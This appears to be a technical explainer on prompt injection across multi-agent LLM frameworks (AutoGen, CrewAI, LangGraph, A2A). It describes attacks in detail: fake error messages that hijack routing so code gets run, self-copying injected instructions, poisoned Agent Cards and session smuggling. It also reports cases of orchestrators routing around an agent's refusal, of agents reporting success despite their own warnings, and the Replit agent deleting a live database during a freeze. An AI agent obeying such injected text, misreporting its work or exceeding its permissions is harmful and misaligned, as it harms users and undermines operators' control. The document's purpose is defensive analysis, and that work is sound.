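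In a group chat, such as AutoGen's Selector, the agents share one conversation and a model picks the next speaker. Magentic-One, a more elaborate AutoGen design, adds a ledger in which the orchestrator tracks the task's progress. A message in the chat can reach several agents at once, and its text can influence which agent speaks next.

LangGraph lets the developer set the edges in advance, so that the records agent always follows the triage agent. The developer also selects which fields of the state each step reads, so the edge to the payments agent could carry only an order number. If a branch depends on a model's output, the email may influence which branch the case takes, but only among those the developer defined.

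The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for reaching agents that run elsewhere, often at another company. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) explains that a remote agent lists its skills in a structured file called an Agent Card. The client agent uses these cards to find a suitable partner and sends it a task. The remote agent then does the work or returns an artifact such as a document. The refund desk might use A2A to ask a delivery company's agent whether the kettle has come back.

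Inside one application, a tool normally logs in with the account the developer gave it, regardless of who started the request. A remote agent uses its operator's accounts, and the application needs a separate login to reach it.

| Form | What text crosses | Who picks the receiver | Whose credentials apply | What code can filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff (AutoGen Swarm, OpenAI Agents SDK) | The conversation, complete in AutoGen Swarm | The model of the agent in control | Those of the receiving agent's tools | The history, at the moment of transfer |
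| Delegation (CrewAI's hierarchical process, agents as tools) | A task and context, then a result | The supervisor's model | Those of the specialist's tools | Both the task and the result, at the supervisor |
| Group chat (AutoGen Selector, Magentic-One) | Messages from the other agents | A model that reads the chat | Those of the speaker's tools | Each message before it joins the chat, and the list of possible speakers |
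| Fixed edges (LangGraph) | The state fields that the next step reads | The developer | Those of each step's tools | Every field, at every edge |
| Remote agent (A2A) | The Agent Card, the task, any further messages and the artifact | The client agent, guided by the cards | Those of the remote operator | Everything that enters or leaves the application |

### The attacks that follow

In each of these forms, text from the kettle email can affect an agent that never opened the email. The next table sorts the attacks by what the attacker gains.

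| Attack | At the refund desk | Which forms are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the routing | A delivery question ends up with the payments agent | Handoffs, delegation, group chats and A2A, plus any graph branch that a model chooses |
| Passing off untrusted text as a colleague's report | The triage agent's summary presents the email's claim as a finding | All five, wherever free text crosses |
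| Claiming another agent's identity | The email includes an approval in the records agent's name | All five if the receiver trusts names in text, and A2A also through false cards |
| Borrowing a more privileged agent's tools | The triage agent can't pay, so it asks the payments agent to | All five, if a privileged agent is on the route |
| Spreading from agent to agent | The email's instructions tell each agent to copy them into its output | Mainly group chats and handoffs with full history, but any form that carries free text |

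### A false error that changes the route

An orchestrator picks the next agent partly on the basis of status reports and error messages. Triedman and colleagues call this information metadata, as opposed to the data that the user asked for. Their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, puts false metadata into a document:

1. The user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment.
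2. The orchestrator tells the file agent to read it.
3. The file begins with a fake error message, which claims that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. Malicious code follows.
4. The file agent returns this text as the result of its work.
5. The orchestrator tries to recover from the apparent error and tells the code-execution agent to run the file.

Security researchers call the file agent in this attack a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing that authority. The orchestrator treats the error message as the file agent's own report, although the attacker wrote it.

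Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph of agents and connections, and a run as a sequence of actions. When agent Aₙ opens the malicious document d′, the attack replaces the rest of the sequence:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → the attacker's sequence.

They tested AutoGen with three ways of picking the next agent, CrewAI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT, another open-source framework. They ran each variant ten times, with three wordings of the error and two of the user's request. An attack counted as successful if the system reached the point of running the malicious code. In the main test, a web page directed the system to download the file, with these results:

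| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper also reports an average for each system, from 45% to 64%, but most of these don't match the unweighted mean of the model rates. For round robin, it reports 58%, but the mean of the four rates above is 76.5%, so the rates for each model are safer to use.

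When the researchers asked the systems directly to run malicious code, GPT-4o refused in 72% of cases and never ran it, and GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6%. Both models did far worse when an error message made running the file seem necessary. The comparison is weaker for the two Gemini models, which never refused the direct request and ran the code in about 40% of cases.

Three older injection templates almost never worked, so a team that tested these systems only with those templates would have found them almost perfectly safe. Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking differs from indirect prompt injection. It fits the usual definition of indirect injection, but it presents an obstacle to the user's task and targets the choice of the next agent.

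The attack's success rate also depended on how it was delivered. With a local file, it succeeded in 97% of runs on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, but in at most 8% on MetaGPT. When one web page contained both the false error and the code, the average success rates on AutoGen fell to 19–22%. On CrewAI with GPT-4o, an attack that had to collect personal data and send it out succeeded in 37% of runs from a local file and 27% from a web page. These rates may be lower because stealing data took more steps than running code.

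A refusal by one agent did not reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it. The code executor ran it anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. An orchestrator that works around failures may also work around refusals unless code outside the model enforces them.

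These models are old as of autumn 2026, and Triedman and colleagues tested no defences, so the rates they measured don't predict how a current system would do. But the attack exploits agents' ability to try another approach when something fails, which developers still want.

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, later reproduced the attack on another framework, Google ADK. In the simplest of its demonstrations, a malicious web page makes a browsing agent pass code to an agent that can run it. The paper reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible on ADK but not how often it works.

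Another demonstration uses a cycle in which the code agent can create web pages, and the browsing agent can visit them and call the code agent again. The first malicious page makes the code agent publish a second page. When the browsing agent visits the second page, it saves a preference for running any code it finds, and that preference affects a later request from the user.

### Why a fixed route isn't enough

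AutoGen's round robin gives agents their turns in a fixed order, so a document can't change which agent goes next. The attack through a web page still succeeded in 60–100% of runs, depending on the model. The order already included the code executor, so the attacker didn't need to get it selected.

Fixed routing therefore helps most when it keeps a dangerous agent off the path. If the shop sent delivery questions from triage to records to mail, they could not reach the payments agent, whatever the email contained. But a refund request has to reach the payments agent, so an attacker needs only to influence what that agent reads.

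Suppose the triage agent writes a note saying, "The customer is due £400, and the records agent has confirmed the amount." The payments agent receives it as a message from another agent, without the original email or the marker showing that the text came from a tool result. A label with the triage agent's name would correctly identify who wrote the note, but it would not show that the claim came from the customer.

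The note also claims another agent's authority. The framework can record which agent produced a message, so code can check whether the records agent issued a confirmation. A model that reads the note can judge it only by its text. In all four frameworks that Lazer and colleagues tested, a privileged agent acted on unchecked delegated requests and on approvals forged in a reviewer's name.

If the payments agent acts on the note, the attacker can use its refund tool without direct access to it. If the developer replaced the note with an order number, code would check the price and the confirmation, which would block both claims. The developer can make this change in any of the forms that run inside the shop's own application, but it is easiest with fixed edges, where the developer already specifies what each step receives.

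Nguyen and Husain point out that AutoGen's explicit transfers leave a clear record of which agent had control, although specialists can pass work to each other without going through the orchestrator. CrewAI's supervisor receives all communication and can filter it in one place, but an attacker who takes over the supervisor can direct every specialist.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A malicious instruction can also include a command to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early study of injection between agents, tested this with text that contained a command to abandon the current task, work for particular agents according to their tools, and a space for data collected along the way. The text also contained a command for each agent to copy all of it into its output, so that the next agent would receive it.

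This lets an attacker combine tools even when no single agent has all of them. In one of the paper's examples, a web-reading agent picks up the instructions, a database agent adds internal records to them, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the records out. At the refund desk, the triage agent would pass on the instructions from the kettle email, the records agent would add the customers' data, and the mail agent would send the data out. For attacks aimed at the user, such as scams, the last agent leaves out the instructions so that the user sees only the malicious result.

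Lee and Tiwari ran chains of agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user requests paired with malicious emails, PDFs and web content. They compared global messaging, where every agent saw the complete message history, with local messaging, where an agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it.

In Lee and Tiwari's tests of self-replicating prompt injections, the success rate was about 20% lower with local messaging, because a single agent that failed to copy the injected instructions could break the chain. With global messaging, later agents could still read the instructions in the shared history. A handoff that passes on the full conversation should therefore spread injections more easily than a narrow delegation message, although Lee and Tiwari didn't compare frameworks.

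Whether self-copying helped the attacker depended on the type of attack and how the agents shared messages. With global messaging, self-copying raised success for scams, malware and manipulated content by 13.92% on GPT-4o, compared with a non-copying version. For data theft, the non-copying version did better by an average of 8.48% once the chain had more than three agents. Agents in the self-copying attack had to retrieve and send data as well as reproduce the text correctly, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. With local messaging, the non-copying version rarely got past two agents.

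GPT-4o was also more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo once it started following an attacker's instructions. Among failed attacks with self-copying text, GPT-4o had ignored the instructions in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to act or made errors, so the attack succeeded less often on it overall. This comparison covers only two models from one company, both now outdated.

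In a separate simulation, agents met in random pairs and talked. Starting from one compromised agent, the instructions reached all 10 agents in the smallest group by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. The instructions also got the model that scored memories to rate them as highly important. Without this, the spread died out after three turns.

### Agents that someone else runs

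In A2A, a client agent chooses a partner using its Agent Card, a description that an outsider may have written. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes how a model may follow text in the card and send user data to the attacker if the application puts the card into the model's prompt without separating it from instructions. A conference talk, *One Agent to Rule Them All*, identifies the same weakness in systems that add an outside agent's card to the delegating agent's instructions. As with tool poisoning, the attack may work even if the malicious agent never receives a task.

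Cards can also mislead without containing instructions. An attacker can register an agent under a name similar to a trusted agent's. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of an agent that asks the network for a partner to summarise emails and receives a forged reply from an attacker. If the refund desk looked for a delivery company's agent this way, it could send a customer's address to the wrong company.

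In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a different attack, which it calls agent session smuggling. The attack begins after the client has connected to a malicious agent. A2A sessions can keep state over many messages, and the malicious agent uses this to insert extra requests between the client's question and the expected answer.

In Unit 42's first demonstration, a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. The user still received the news summary, and an ordinary chat interface would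 probably have shown nothing else.

A malicious agent can respond to another agent's answer with a further question, which a malicious document can't do. Unit 42 reported no success rates for this attack and had not seen it outside its own tests. The attack relies on the client agent's trust in the other agent, and Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

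Following the protocol gives little protection against this kind of persuasion. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent gets an internal one to use a sensitive MCP tool without breaking any protocol rule or gaining extra privileges. A monitor that looks only for malformed messages or failed logins would miss this attack.

Cryptographically signed Agent Cards help against impersonation because the client can verify who issued a card and whether anyone has changed it. The signature can't show that the agent behind the card will behave well, and Unit 42 acknowledges that an attacker may subvert a trusted agent. If an attacker took control of the delivery company's real agent, its card would still pass the check.

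### Which defences held

Lee and Tiwari tested defences that add text to prompts. Their own, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the next model can distinguish the message from a user's request. Used alone, it reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. This is consistent with the refund desk example, where the triage agent's note is correctly labelled but contains a false claim.

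A defence called marking inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' messages from the user's. It stopped every attack at first, but an attack adapted to neutralise the symbol succeeded in 76% of attempts.

Combining defences worked much better. LLM Tagging stopped every attack when combined with marking, let 3% through when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and let 16% through when combined with a repeated copy of the user's request. These results come from handwritten attacks on old models, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated prompts might get past the defences. The combinations are easy to add, but the model still decides whether to follow an injected instruction.

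A check on one agent can also miss text that arrives by another path. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, the browsing agent used a model to inspect content from the web. The attacker put instructions after the `#` in a web address, which the user then pasted into the request. The instructions got through because the check covered only web content.

Trail of Bits recommends that the orchestration layer attach the source of each input to the message, add to that record as the message passes between agents, and block forbidden transitions before anything runs. The browsing agent could then report what a page contains, but code in that layer would stop it from passing the page's text to the code executor. This check would not depend on a model recognising the attack, but Trail of Bits gives no measurements of how well it works or how many legitimate tasks it would block.

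Unit 42 proposes comparing each message from a remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if the topic drifts. This might catch a share purchase when the user had asked for news. It would be less useful at the refund desk, because a request for a larger refund is on topic. Unit 42 also proposes confirming actions through a separate channel that no model can influence, which suits payments better. Unit 42 published no test results for either proposal, and its parent company sells protection for agents.

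*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests defences built into the architecture of a six-agent system. Across 14 types of attack, four defences together reduce the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. This is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 4.2% chance, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide.

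### Reachable permissions

Because work passes between agents, the triage agent's own list of tools understates what the kettle email can affect. A better measure is the agent's reachable permissions, the union of the tool sets of all agents that can be reached from it along handoff edges, including its own. If T(b) is the set of tools of agent b, the reachable permissions of agent a are

R(a) = ⋃ T(b), for b = a and every b to which a path of handoffs leads from a.

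The following calculation uses an invented refund desk where each agent has one tool. The triage agent can hand a case to the records agent, which can hand it to the payments agent or, for simple questions, directly to the mail agent. The payments agent can also hand it to the mail agent. The last column shows the result if the developer removes the handoff from records to payments and a clerk starts the payments agent instead.

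| Agent | Own tool | Reachable permissions before | After removing records → payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Fetch email | Fetch email, query customers, issue refund, send mail | Fetch email, query customers, send mail |
| Records | Query customers | Query customers, issue refund, send mail | Query customers, send mail |
| Payments | Issue refund | Issue refund, send mail | Issue refund, send mail |
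| Mail | Send mail | Send mail | Send mail |

After the change, the kettle email can no longer reach the refund tool through handoffs. The clerk might still follow the email's instructions, and the email can still reach the customer query and outgoing mail tools, which an attacker needs to steal records.

Removing the edge from records to mail instead would not change the "before" column, because the case could still reach mail through payments. A developer who removes edges one at a time without recalculating could easily miss this route. Adding an edge that let the mail agent return unusual cases to triage would allow all four agents to reach all four tools.

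The calculation should also include paths other than explicit handoffs, such as shared memory. When a specialist returns a result to a supervisor, the supervisor reads it and may delegate again, so each specialist could reach the tools of all the others. In a group chat where any agent can speak next, every agent has the same reachable permissions.

The shop can't complete the calculation for a remote agent, because the other company may not list all of the agent's skills on its Agent Card, and the agent may pass the task to other agents that the shop doesn't know about. The shop can still control what it sends and what its own agents may do with the reply.

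Reachable permissions set an upper limit on the tools an injection might use, but they don't measure how likely it is to succeed. They also don't distinguish a refund tool that can pay any amount from one that can pay only the price of the order, so two designs with the same reachable permissions can put very different sums at risk.

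## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Once developers know which tools an injection could reach, they need to limit what those tools can do and when they run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP still attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy in its 2026 list, and advises developers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model. Microsoft gives designers a similar rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it can do for a user.

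### Tools that do more than the task needs

Excessive functionality often comes from toolkits or MCP servers that bundle a dozen functions, because registering all of them takes less work than picking the two an agent needs. A single open-ended tool can cause the same problem. OWASP gives the example of an extension that should run one shell command but fails to block others, and recommends building a narrow tool, such as one that only writes files.

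CrewAI lets developers further restrict an agent's tools for each task. As Del Rosario and colleagues explained in September 2025, an agent's tool list contains every tool it could use, and a task's own list overrides it. The shop could give the payments agent a lookup tool and a refund tool, then allow only the lookup tool while the agent checks an order. But if the developer doesn't define a list for the task, the task inherits all of the agent's tools.

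For LangGraph, the same guide suggests a plan that names one tool for each step. The executor then creates a temporary agent with only that tool, so the agent can't send mail during a calculation, for example. However, a model writes the plan and could still name a tool the job doesn't need. A fixed limit on which tools each role can use would prevent this, but CrewAI had no such feature at the time.

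### Whose login a tool uses

A tool that uses a single account for all users tends to have access to everyone's data. OWASP recommends that a tool act with the individual user's rights, for example through OAuth, a standard that lets people grant a program limited access without giving it their password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

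This advice suits an assistant that works for one logged-in employee. It is harder to apply at the refund desk, where the person who sent the kettle email has no login and the agent works for the shop. With a clerk's login, the agent could access every customer's records. The shop's code could instead issue a temporary credential for each case that gives access only to that case's order. The database would then reject any request from the model for other customers' records.

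Another protection is to keep passwords away from the model. An article by the security company Sophos in SC Media describes a process outside the agent that adds the password after the agent has written its request. A hijacked agent can't reveal a password it never receives, but if it also writes the web address, it can send the request and the added password to an attacker's server. The article therefore recommends sealed tools, where the agent picks a tool and its parameters and a separate program controls the address, the headers and the login. The agent still chooses parameters such as the amount of a refund, so a sealed refund tool also needs a limit on that amount.

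### Settings that give an agent more freedom

Excessive autonomy can come from a default the developer never changed. The table combines defaults from earlier sections with two new ones. The Agent Framework entry, from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), concerns an optional security feature called FIDES. The OpenClaw entry comes from SC Media.

| Framework | What the developer leaves out | What happens |
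|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (September 2025) | A tool list for a task | The task gets all of the agent's tools |
| LangChain (1.x releases, 2026) | A tool's name in `interrupt_on` | The tool runs without review |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for JavaScript (April 2026) | An approval policy for a hosted MCP tool | The tool runs without review |
| Microsoft Agent Framework with FIDES (1.3.0, May 2026) | A security label on a tool's output | The framework treats the output as trusted and public |
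| OpenClaw (2026) | The sandbox setting | Tool calls run on the gateway's own machine |

In every row, an omission gives the agent more freedom without causing a failure that would alert the developer. Microsoft is asking users whether FIDES should treat unlabelled output as untrusted instead. CrewAI's hierarchical process is stricter about delegation, since the developer has to set `allow_delegation` to true before a manager agent can pass on work.

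Developers can also limit the number of steps in a run. A normal refund takes four tool calls, so a limit of six would leave room for an error or two. It would stop an agent that copies customer records one at a time, but not the attack described earlier, which also takes four calls because it fetches the records with one broad query. A general-purpose limit has to allow for much longer jobs, so the shop should set its own.

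### The Replit deletion

Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, without any injected text that a filter could have blocked. Its ability to delete tables was not clearly excessive, because developers often rebuild test databases and a coding agent may well need to delete tables to do so. Its permissions were excessive because it could delete live data during the freeze. Its autonomy was also excessive because no person or program stopped the deletion for confirmation.

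The freeze evidently didn't restrict the agent's database account, or the deletion would have failed. A freeze that the database enforces works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. During normal work, the agent could use an account that can access only a test copy, and a separate release process could have the login for the live database. The refund desk should take the same precaution with its records agent, which might otherwise delete customer records it wrongly identifies as duplicates.

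### The Rule of Two at the refund desk

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for dangerous combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

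If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

The next table applies the rule to the four-agent refund desk. The middle column is based only on each agent's own tools. The last column also includes what the agent receives from the other agents if they pass on free text and customer data.

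| Agent | Alone | Connected to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A | A |
| Records | B | A, B |
| Payments | B, C | A, B, C |
| Mail | C | A, B, C |
| Whole refund desk | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Each agent passes the test when considered alone, but starting an agent with a new context helps only if untrusted text stays out of it. When the triage agent's note carries a sentence from the kettle email to the payments agent, the payments agent has all three properties, even though a developer could argue that its separate context makes it a separate session. If the payments agent received only an order number that code had checked, it would have only two of them.

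Labeling the triage agent with a single letter slightly understates its access. An agent that can search the whole inbox has access to private data, so it also has property B.

The rule also leaves room for judgment about which recipients to trust, because Meta lets an agent with A and B send mail to trusted recipients without approval. If the refund desk trusts the address on each order and the kettle's buyer is the attacker, the shop would be sending other customers' records to an approved address. It has to restrict which records go into a reply as well as who receives it.

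Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This loss has to be permanent because the web text remains in the context.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems, but it complies because it filters out untrusted data. Replit's agent could have complied in the same way and still deleted the database.

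### Fixing the plan first

An agent that answers strangers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds needs all three properties. Some designs allow all three but are meant to keep untrusted text from determining what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside content. Tool results can still fill in arguments that the plan left open.

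In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The plan fixes the two tools the assistant will use and the boss's address, so a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but not its recipient. The design does not protect against malicious instructions in the user's own request, such as instructions pasted from a website.

A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible and somewhat more expensive to run. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, the planning call can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, which may be more than a step-by-step agent needs for a whole simple task. The user also waits longer for the first action.

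*SPA* (2026) tests one plan-first design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in areas such as banking and travel and plants injections in what they read. The agent completed 53.0% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs. All four successful attacks were in banking. The model might have failed some of the other 47% of tasks even without a fixed plan.

### Plan-then-execute in three frameworks

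Del Rosario and colleagues show how to implement the pattern in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen as of September 2025. Their implementations differ in how firmly they fix the plan.

In LangGraph, the developer defines one node that writes the plan and another that carries out the next step. The plan is a field in the state, and ordinary code reads it to determine whether to continue or stop. Del Rosario and colleagues cite re-planning as a main reason to use LangGraph. A re-planning node is useful when a tool fails, but it also lets a model change the plan after reading outside text. The shop could leave that node out, or give it only error codes, not the tool's full output. LangChain's older ready-made class for this pattern is experimental, and the guide advises against using it in production.

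CrewAI's hierarchical process resembles plan-then-execute, but the manager agent reads each specialist's result and can then delegate something else. Triedman and colleagues exploited this freedom in their experiments with false error messages. Because the plan isn't fixed, the process's main protection is the tool list on each task.

AutoGen has no ready-made version. The guide recommends a group chat in which a Python function picks the next speaker, so that code controls the order. If the function reacts to messages, as the guide's example does when code fails, a message can still affect which programmed branch comes next. A simpler method uses one chat to write the plan and a second to carry it out. The executor then gets the plan as text in its context, and its model could depart from the plan unless code checks each call. Since Microsoft has retired AutoGen, few new projects should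 need either method.

### Two models, one without tools

Plan-then-execute may still let a model with tools read the kettle email while it fills in an argument. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping such text away from that model altogether. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools.
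2. When the work involves untrusted text, the privileged model calls a quarantined model, which reads the text and has no tools.
3. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model sees only the variable's name.
4. When the privileged model uses that name in a tool call, the software inserts the value at the last moment.

At the refund desk, the quarantined model could read the kettle email and extract the order number. The privileged model would request a lookup of `$ORDER` without seeing the hidden sentences, so they couldn't make it call another tool.

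Attackers could still make the quarantined model return a false answer. If the task is to find a reply address, for example, the email can supply the attacker's address, and the software will insert it into the mail call as instructed. The privileged model can't detect the substitution because it never receives the value.

The pattern also complicates some decisions. The privileged model can't choose between a refund and a repair if it isn't allowed access to the customer's request. The quarantined model can select from a fixed list, such as "refund", "repair" or "other", and pass the selection to the privileged model. This prevents injected instructions from reaching the privileged model, but an attacker can still cause the quarantined model to select the wrong option.

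### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two designs and adds a check on where data came from. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and applies a security policy before each tool call.

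For the refund desk, the privileged model might write a program like this simplified one:

```
email  = fetch_email(latest)
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order  = query_customers(number)
reply  = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", email, order)
issue_refund(order, amount = order.price)
send_mail(to = order.address, body = reply)
```

The interpreter records that `number` came from a customer's email through a model, and that `order.address` came from the shop's database through a lookup using that number. The shop could set a policy that mail may go only to an address from the database, and that a reply may contain only that customer's records. If the privileged model mistakenly wrote a program that took the address from the email, the dual-model pattern alone would send the message. CaMeL would refuse the call because the address did not come from the database.

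False data can still pass through a correct program. The email could name a stranger's order, and the shop would refund someone who had never complained. A policy could require the order to belong to the sender, but no data-flow policy can establish whether the kettle is broken. The hidden sentences can also affect the wording of the reply.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) finds the same weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fixed plan has to allow for obstacles such as cookie banners, and an attacker can fake one. The paper's strongest check compared answers from two models, one given the screenshot and the other given the page's code. The check could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without disrupting harmless tasks, and an attack that altered pixels got past both models.

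The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and its policies being correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formally verified interpreter for a similar approach, reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some realistic tasks require softer rules, which its own design requires developers to state explicitly.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on 97 harmless tasks, and it completed only 29. The paper's own system completed 59. Its developers had an interest in the comparison, and adapting the code may have lowered CaMeL's score.

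A benchmark's tool descriptions can matter too. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's structure in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this structure. Adding it is a modest job that a team does once for each set of tools.

Three papers measured the trade-off between security and utility on AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports figures for two policies run in the same enforcement tool.

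| Design | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, adapted (*SecureClaw*) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Fixed plan (*SPA*) | 53.0% | At most 0.4% |
| Fixed plan with labels on data (*SPA*) | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |
| FIDES policy (*Formal Policy Enforcement*) | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy (*Formal Policy Enforcement*) | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The papers used different setups, so only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. In *SPA*, adding labels stopped the last four successful attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. About 53% of runs stopped at the label check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a more trusted tool. A refund does this when it takes the order number from an email.

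The last two rows suggest that much of the loss comes from broad policies. The FIDES policy propagates labels through everything the agent handles, while the provenance policy checks the origin of data. Agents using the provenance policy completed nearly twice as many tasks as those using FIDES, with a slightly higher attack rate. Under either policy, agents completed about as many tasks when attacked as when not attacked.

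Task completion also depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) tests a design that offers the agent another way to finish when a policy blocks a step. Removing parts of this recovery mechanism lowered completion on one benchmark to 35.0% or 56.5%, depending on the part, although no attack succeeded in either case. *APPA* does not use AgentDojo because AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer work on leading models, even without a defence. The near-zero attack rates in the table may therefore be partly due to the models, whereas the lost tasks are due to the defence.

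Token use also rises. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. On computer tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* measured 1.88 times the tokens for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES, which called the planner again with the full history at every step.

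### FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework

SC Media's Sophos article claims that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, which are finished agents, not frameworks for building them. Among frameworks, Microsoft Agent Framework has come close to doing so with FIDES, which it has included since version 1.3.0. Microsoft announced FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on.

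FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to a user's identity. When a tool uses labelled content, the tool's result takes the strictest combination of the labels. Before each tool call, the framework compares the labels in the context with what the tool accepts. If they don't match, it blocks the call or asks a person.

By default, FIDES also hides untrusted tool results from the main model and shows it a reference instead. A quarantined model without tools reads the text when necessary. This is nearly the original dual-model pattern. The main difference from CaMeL is that the main model picks each step as it goes instead of writing a whole program in advance.

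In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report whose hidden instructions tell it to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. With hiding turned off, the model may obey the injection and open the file. Opening it makes the context private, and the framework then blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public content.

The refund desk is harder to protect this way because every refund begins with an email. If the refund tool is blocked whenever untrusted text is in the context, it can't issue any refunds. The shop could have a clerk approve each one, or set the tool to accept untrusted text and rely on the tool's own limit. Microsoft acknowledges that the labels can be too strict, because one untrusted item marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

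### Labels that spread between agents

Splitting the refund desk into four agents can keep an untrusted or private label from reaching everything at once. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using a simulation without language models. Agents passed data between tool calls, some calls added a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled data kept the label. The researchers used the share of calls with the label as a measure of lost usefulness, since a policy would probably block many of them.

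With five agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3. In these layouts, messages pass through agents that don't need them, and those agents pick up the label. Connecting every agent to every other avoided this extra spread.

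But a fully connected system is the worst design in terms of reachable permissions, because every agent can reach every tool. It also has more connections to watch, 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. More links make sense for the shop only if code reliably checks every call. Gregory and colleagues also found that putting the sensitive tools on a few agents reduced the spread, which would suit a shop that already keeps customer data with the records agent. No layout prevented the spread entirely, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. At the refund desk, code could remove the untrusted label from an order number after confirming that the order belongs to the sender.

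Running CaMeL separately in each agent doesn't restrict the messages agents send one another, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to cover them.

### What a sandbox can't contain

A sandbox limits the damage from code that an agent runs. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, when the developer sets `use_docker` to true, AutoGen runs the code in a new container, returns the output and discards the container. Code that tries to delete the host's files can then delete only files inside the container.

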